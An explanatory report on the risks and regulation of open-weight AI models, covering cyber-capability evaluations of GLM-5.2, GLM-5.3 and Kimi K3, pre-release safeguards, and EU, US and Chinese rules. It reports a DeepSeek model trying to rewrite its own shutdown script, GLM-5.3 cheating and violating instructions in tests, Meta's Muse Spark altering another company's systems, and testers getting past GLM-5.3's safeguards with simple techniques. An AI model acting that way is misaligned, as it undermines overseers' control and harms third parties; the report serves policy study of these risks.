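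Suppose criminals would carry out 200 successful attacks a year without the release and 230 with it. The marginal risk of the release is 30 more attacks a year. If defenders could use the same weights to stop 40 attacks, the total would fall to 190, and the release would reduce harm.

To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues recommend starting from a specific threat. The analyst then asks how serious the threat already is, how well existing defences work, what evidence there is that open models make it worse, and how easily people could defend against the added risk. The analyst should also state the assumptions behind the answer.

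Casper and O'Brien's team report that altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The added risk of hacking is harder to assess because it depends on which other models attackers can use. Releasing a model's weights can add risk even if a stronger closed model exists, because attackers would have to get past the closed model's safeguards. The release adds little risk if an earlier open model is already as useful for hacking.

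### How far open models lag in hacking

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks and long simulated attacks.

The 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking codes. The difficulty ranged from a level for technically minded beginners to one for people with more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

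The main long test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

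AISI concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, so the real cost of running the weights may differ.

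The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier targets than a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

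CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the same four-month lag for hacking and a lag of about six months for overall ability. CAISI combined many tests into one scale, on which

(odds of success for model A) / (odds for model B) = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If model B has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance.

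The gap varied greatly between tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Leading models already score near the maximum on the public test and may have been trained on its questions, so its scores can understate how far an open model is behind.

Results also depend on the skill tested. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. CAISI's tests included writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack), and there GLM-5.2 was clearly behind.

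### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. In a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. One success is too few for a reliable rate, but an attacker who can repeat an attempt cheaply may need only one. Kimi K3 was weaker at exploits. In tests on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average.

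Z.ai reports a larger improvement in GLM-5.3, which it announced in August. The table combines numbers from Cornelißen and from Baptista and Chen (2026). Mythos 5 is the version of Anthropic's model that is available to vetted users.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
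| ExploitGym: exploit tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: exploit tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model violated its instructions in separate tests. A company that runs such a model itself has no provider monitoring it for this behaviour.

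Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reached the most worrying conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is within the margin of error, which is about 4.6 points if the attempts were independent. On this test, the open model was four or five months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 slightly further behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

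Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers or governments come to see open ones as dangerous. Other testers support its account of GLM-5.3's abilities, but the comparison of safeguards comes from Anthropic alone. That comparison also covers only the techniques Anthropic tried, and Anthropic's threat report describes hackers who misused Claude with stolen keys. CAISI did find that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. Prompt-based tests measure only how easily an ordinary user can misuse a model, since someone with the weights can remove the refusals.

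### Who can use the lag

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model finds a flaw in April and the software's maker fixes it by June, an attacker who gets an equally capable open model in August can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

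But finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it and users install the repair. A hospital that updates its software once a year may still be exposed when the open model arrives. Defenders also need access to the strongest models during the lag. Commercial safeguards can block the work of defenders whom providers haven't approved, as they did for Hugging Face, and those defenders may have to wait for an open model. Attackers have to wait too, unless they get past a closed model's safeguards.

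Open models can shorten the wait for defenders who lack special access. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

There is little direct evidence of harm from GLM-5.3 so far. According to Blanco, Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and no provider has logs that could show it. Axios also reported that the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight model, since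 open-source agent software can run on a closed model.

### Safeguards built in before release

A developer's filters and bans don't apply to copies of a model that other people run, so the developer has to act before releasing the weights. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data from which they had removed text relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

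The filter also removed many harmless documents, and a model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use it if a prompt or search tool supplies it. Casper and O'Brien's team note that OpenAI's attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, so success seems to depend on how the filtering is done. From the studies so far, they conclude that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Removing everything useful for writing exploits might also make a model bad at finding and fixing flaws.

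Developers could also train a model so that certain abilities sit in separate modules, then leave those modules out of the public version. A hosted version for vetted users could keep them. Tse and colleagues say researchers have shown this only at small scale.

Tamper-resistant training is instead meant to make safeguards hard to remove from a finished model. Tse and colleagues call this one of the central unsolved problems. Unlearning doesn't solve it, because other researchers have easily broken the leading methods. Some earlier tests also made safeguards look more durable than they were. Casper and O'Brien's team doubt that any safeguard can survive unlimited fine-tuning, so the realistic aim is to make removal take a lot of resources.

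Worst-case testing estimates how dangerous a model could become once users alter it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, though it may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss.

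Such a test shows only the abilities that the testers managed to bring out, and others may later bring out more with new methods or tools. The government tests of GLM-5.2 were less demanding. For example, CAISI didn't test a version without refusals. That may have made little difference for exploits, since the model didn't refuse to write them, but it could matter more in biology. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger models, so a reassuring result for a small model may not apply to a larger successor.

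### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because, as Cornelißen reports, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave wider access through an API and published the weights on 28 August.

A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia AI is not a neutral source, because it later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai.

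Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training are included in the released weights, and Anthropic found in tests a month later that simple techniques could often defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards. The delay was therefore useful mainly for evaluating the model and giving the chosen partners a head start, though two weeks is a short time to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them.

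GLM-5.3's licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The rule doesn't cover smaller hosts or people who run the model themselves, and criminals would ignore it.

### How Concordia AI and Z.ai propose to decide

A November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues describes how a developer of open models might make this decision by sorting a planned release into one of three zones.

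| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies that others have altered | Publish the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted users or an API |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

To choose a zone, the developer considers what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could withstand the damage. The developer should assess the most a well-resourced group could get out of the weights, not just how the model behaves as released. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A model that is too dangerous to release now might be acceptable a year later if defences have improved.

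The framework has no formula for combining these factors, and Tse and colleagues accept that different people may judge the same model differently. A developer that wants to release a model has a commercial reason to judge it leniently.

The yellow zone is particularly hard to apply. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but the last stage was an unrestricted download, after which Z.ai could not limit who used the model. A staged release that ends this way is safe only if the risk has become acceptable for altered copies too, which is the test for the green zone. Staging can help the developer check this and give defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove.

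Tse and colleagues also use marginal risk to decide how much testing a model needs. They recommend the most intensive testing for releases more capable than the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them. This saves effort on models that add little risk, but the threshold rises as closed models improve. A model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release, could eventually fall well below the best closed models and qualify for lighter measures.

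Small increases can also add up. If each of ten releases raised the expected harm by 5%, the total would rise by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically check whether the overall trend has changed what is safe to release. If a developer decides only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it must rely mostly on others to limit the harm. Hosting sites can remove copies and defenders can repair the flaws the model exploits, but people who already have the weights can keep using them.

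## The rules on release and testing, and the dispute over them

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3 and who could test it first. Governments have begun to take over some of these decisions. A European Union law covers both hosted and downloadable models, with lighter duties for some open releases. The United States has state laws, an unpublished federal framework and several competing bills. China closely regulates AI services for its own public but has so far let developers publish weights.

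### The European Union

The EU's AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers that put a new model on the EU market to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

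Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to do the first two. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Developers must still provide the copyright policy and the summary, because weights don't show what was in the training data.

Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify as "free and open-source" if it bans commercial use or requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Kimi K3's licence requires such an agreement from larger companies that sell access to the model, so Moonshot probably couldn't claim the exemption for it.

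The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the estimate counts only those weights. The developer of a model that reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

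Developers of models with systemic risk, including open-weight models, must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for a planned open release because compliance may be harder to ensure afterwards.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission (2025), developers can rely on the Code's safety and security chapter to comply with the duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to test these models internally and to have independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. They also agree to give some outside researchers free access after release, including to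 a version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for testing in good faith. The last promise resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Most large American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

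The Commission can download open weights like anyone else, so its most important power over an open-weight model is to demand documents. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This works well for a hosted model, but a developer that has published weights can only take down its own download page and cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

### Federal policy in the United States

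In July 2024, the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported that there was too little evidence to justify restricting models with widely available weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. Open models were far less capable at hacking then than they are now.

President Trump signed an executive order on 3 June 2026 that called for a framework for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later, the government used export controls to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials previewed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. Participation was voluntary, and open-weight models were exempt, though officials said they might include those models later.

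The administration decided not to publish the framework, citing national security and saying that it was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none "to hide how the program works". Some people in the industry also complained that they had little guidance. Developers can't easily tell whether a model is ready if they don't know what counts as failing.

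The government has since gone further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say that a bill requiring approval before release would effectively formalise the administration's current approach. If so, the review is now largely mandatory in practice, and an exemption from it matters much more than it did in August.

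### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would fall below California's threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to use any. The law has no exemption for open weights.

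The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, uses the same threshold and adds duties for companies with higher revenue and AI spending. The table follows the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Revenue and AI spending cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
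| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers open-weight models as well as hosted ones. It lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that already sells a model through an API would have to publish a new report if releasing the weights required a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

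Under the bill, regulators assessing catastrophic risk would ignore information that is already public, unless the only other source is another foundation model. The developer of an open model would therefore find it harder to argue that its model is harmless because an earlier one gives the same answers. Officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Distillation and more efficient training methods may produce dangerous models with fewer operations, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

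The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless renewed. The government would have to state its reasons in writing, justify them at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and defend them in court if challenged. It could not use any other power to restrict a model on these grounds. Anthropic had asked for this kind of process after the June suspension.

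The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties in the same areas, which would have affected SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. An earlier federal draft included a three-year limit on state laws about AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before release. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

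Senators are negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block an unsafe model, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

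A licensing law could also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### China

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A company that hosts GLM-5.3 for Chinese consumers therefore has duties that don't apply to someone who downloads the model in another country.

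In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, said that countries should encourage open source and openness in AI. Some observers took this as support for publishing weights whatever the risk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, because Xi also called for security, controllability and better precautions against loss of control. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness with these safeguards.

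Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so it must have considered models such as Kimi K3 an acceptable risk. Open releases have brought these companies users and attention abroad, and they challenge the high prices of American models. Webster thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to change the policy, because the state already monitors online communication closely and the best models need expensive hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be a more plausible reason to change it.

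Chinese developers have started to set their own limits. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk policy with separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). For every model it plans to release, DeepSeek will run tests without the filters it uses on its own servers (Liu, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and DeepSeek will assign the model one of three levels in each area.

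| Level | Ability compared with other models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best hosted models | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best hosted models | Committee approval, and evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's limit for unacceptable risk |

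According to ChinaTechNews, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. A regulator that tested only the hosted version would have greatly underestimated how often the model does this when people run the weights themselves.

As in the framework by Tse and colleagues, a model could move to a less strict level just because a competitor has published a stronger model. The committee's members also come mainly from within DeepSeek. Liu says it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

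The next table summarises how the main rules treat the two forms of access.

| Rule | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation and copyright duties, plus testing if the model poses systemic risk | Fewer documentation duties under a free licence, but no exemption at systemic risk |
| US federal framework, as of August 2026 | Voluntary review before release | Exempt |
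| California's SB 53 | Public reports and, for large developers, a safety framework | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (not law) | Reports, audits and possible emergency orders | The same, and releasing weights can require a new report |
| China's 2023 rules | Security assessment and registration for many public services | No specific duty to get approval |

### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models led the industry to defend open weights in general. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which has more than 250 signatories, argues that open weights let organisations use advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices. According to the letter, open weights also increase competition, give customers control over their data, and let them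 change provider. The letter adds that wide access lets more people find and fix faults, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

Many signatories of the letter against bans on open-weight models would benefit from keeping those models available. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run their own models, and companies such as CoreWeave and Together AI rent out hardware or host open models. Start-ups want cheap models to build on. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they sell closed models. Both have released open-weight models, and signing the letter commits them to very little.

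The June suspension of Fable 5 and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the attack on its systems both support the argument about control. The argument about competition is plausible too, since any company with the hardware can host the same weights and undercut the others on price. But a few developers still make most of the popular base models, so more hosts don't necessarily mean more independent models.

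The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker. Programmers can find a faulty line of source code and send everyone a correction. A fault in a model's weights can't be traced to a line like that, so fixing it usually means retraining the model. According to the letter itself, modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied within days in a statement that Anthropic published. He said the company had never called for a ban, and described open-weight models without dangerous abilities as a public good. He worries most that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. A ban on American companies using Chinese open models wouldn't prevent this, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret.

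His second worry is that people could use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models could be misaligned. He thinks open weights may make this worse, but that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help much either, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan such attacks.

Amodei instead wants stricter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. He would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities.

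Anthropic would gain from the first two measures, which would slow competitors that offer similar models at lower prices. It would also have to take the tests, but they could be harder for open-weight developers to pass. A closed provider can point to its filters and account checks, while an open developer has to show that its model is safe even after others have removed its refusals. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for a model with dangerous abilities. For the most capable models, mandatory testing could therefore work much like a ban on releasing weights, depending on what counts as a pass. Amodei says that release should depend on the test results, and that better methods of training open models may help.

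Amodei and the letter also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The answer probably differs by field. In software, the same model can find a flaw and help repair it, and a company can often install the repair within days. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. This is a forecast, but it is a good reason not to assume that experience with software applies to viruses.

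Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can measure how much a model helps an attacker in a simulation, but it can't show how many hospitals will install a patch or how fast a country can make a vaccine. Someone would still have to weigh these facts and decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Could a government enforce a ban?

A ban is easiest to enforce before a developer publishes the weights. The US government can order an American company not to release a model, and Webster thinks the Chinese government could do the same to a Chinese company. Neither government can give that order to a company in the other country.

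Enforcement becomes much harder after a model's weights are published. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban could reach. A banned model would still exist, but ordinary companies would avoid it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise says that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

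How well cloud companies could police the use of released models depends partly on the model's size. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. At about $25,000 per chip, the chips alone would cost $875,000. Most criminals would have to rent the hardware, and a cloud company could check what they run, though this would reduce customers' privacy. A small distilled model can run on a personal computer, where no cloud company could check its use.

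Foreign hosts are a problem at any size. MacCarthy accepts this and proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared risks, with access to the American market as an incentive. Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global to work, and believes limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it would be in China's interest.

The proposed ban on American businesses using Chinese models, which prompted the letter, would therefore be fairly easy to enforce against the businesses but would do little about attackers. A rule that stops developers from publishing dangerous models would do more, but only in countries that adopt it.

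### Does an exemption reward release?

MacCarthy opposes general bans on open models but wants the federal review to include these models. He argues that publishing the weights is a business decision, so it shouldn't determine whether a developer has to reduce its model's risks.

Meta is his main example. During a cybersecurity test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because the testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured the test. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, four weeks after putting the model on its public API. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would have exempted that model from the new federal review without making it any less likely to break into other systems.

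MacCarthy is less convincing when he says that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models through distillation or fine-tuning. Distillation produces a different, often weaker model and leaves the original's filters in place. A provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training data and the finished model, but nobody checks what people do to downloaded weights.

Exempting open models from review rewards release in principle, because two developers with equally dangerous models face different rules. While the review was voluntary, the reward was probably too small to change many decisions. When a company publishes its weights, every hosting company can sell the same model, so a business that depends on API fees could lose far more than it would save by avoiding a review. The incentive would be stronger for a company like Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising,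 and for any developer that expected to fail the review. It would also grow if the government could delay or block closed models but not open ones.

The EU's exemption gives developers much less incentive to publish weights. It saves them some paperwork and ends once the model poses systemic risk, so they can't avoid the safety tests by publishing the weights.

### Would mandatory testing create a queue?

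Opponents of mandatory testing worry that American companies would have to wait for approval while foreign competitors carried on. The July letter similarly warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Delays can build up quickly. If developers submit three models a month and a government laboratory can test only two, twelve models will be waiting after a year, and a new submission would wait six months. That is about as long as the best open models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking.

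The size of this problem depends on how the law is designed. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a shortage of testers would delay products. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on private verifiers, who would assess the largest developers continuously and would not have to approve each release. They would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. This avoids a queue, but a dangerous model could be on sale, or its weights online, before anyone stopped it. A delay of weeks is therefore easier to justify before releasing weights than before offering a hosted model.

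Private verifiers also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. The bill would require them to show their independence before getting a licence, and a congressional watchdog would report on it every year. OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Support from large companies is a reason for caution because they can afford audits more easily than small companies can. The bill's spending thresholds reduce this concern by exempting most small developers from the most expensive duties.

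A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Others want the government to help American developers make open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will leave the field to China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. Companies might switch to American models if these were as good and as cheap as the Chinese ones. But older, dangerous models would still be available, so government support would help the United States compete more than it would reduce misuse.

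### Concentration and sovereignty

Some supporters of open weights care more about who controls the technology than about price or safety. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of AI through APIs. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, and the figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. But if the figure is roughly right, a decision by one provider or one government could disrupt a large part of the economy.

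The June suspension shows that this can happen. A foreign hospital or ministry with a downloaded model could have kept using it. This is the best argument for open weights as a matter of national sovereignty, and it applies to dependence on China as well as on the United States. A country that runs a Chinese model on its own computers doesn't need China's permission to keep using it, though it may still depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

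Open weights do less to protect individuals from an authoritarian state. Few people can afford to run the strongest models, and Webster notes that Chinese developers build some political discipline into the weights before release. Users with enough skill can train some of this out, but in China they would still have to communicate over networks that the state monitors. The state can also download the same weights and has far more computing power to run them. Small offline models may help people ask questions without a company or government seeing them, although this privacy also protects people with harmful aims.
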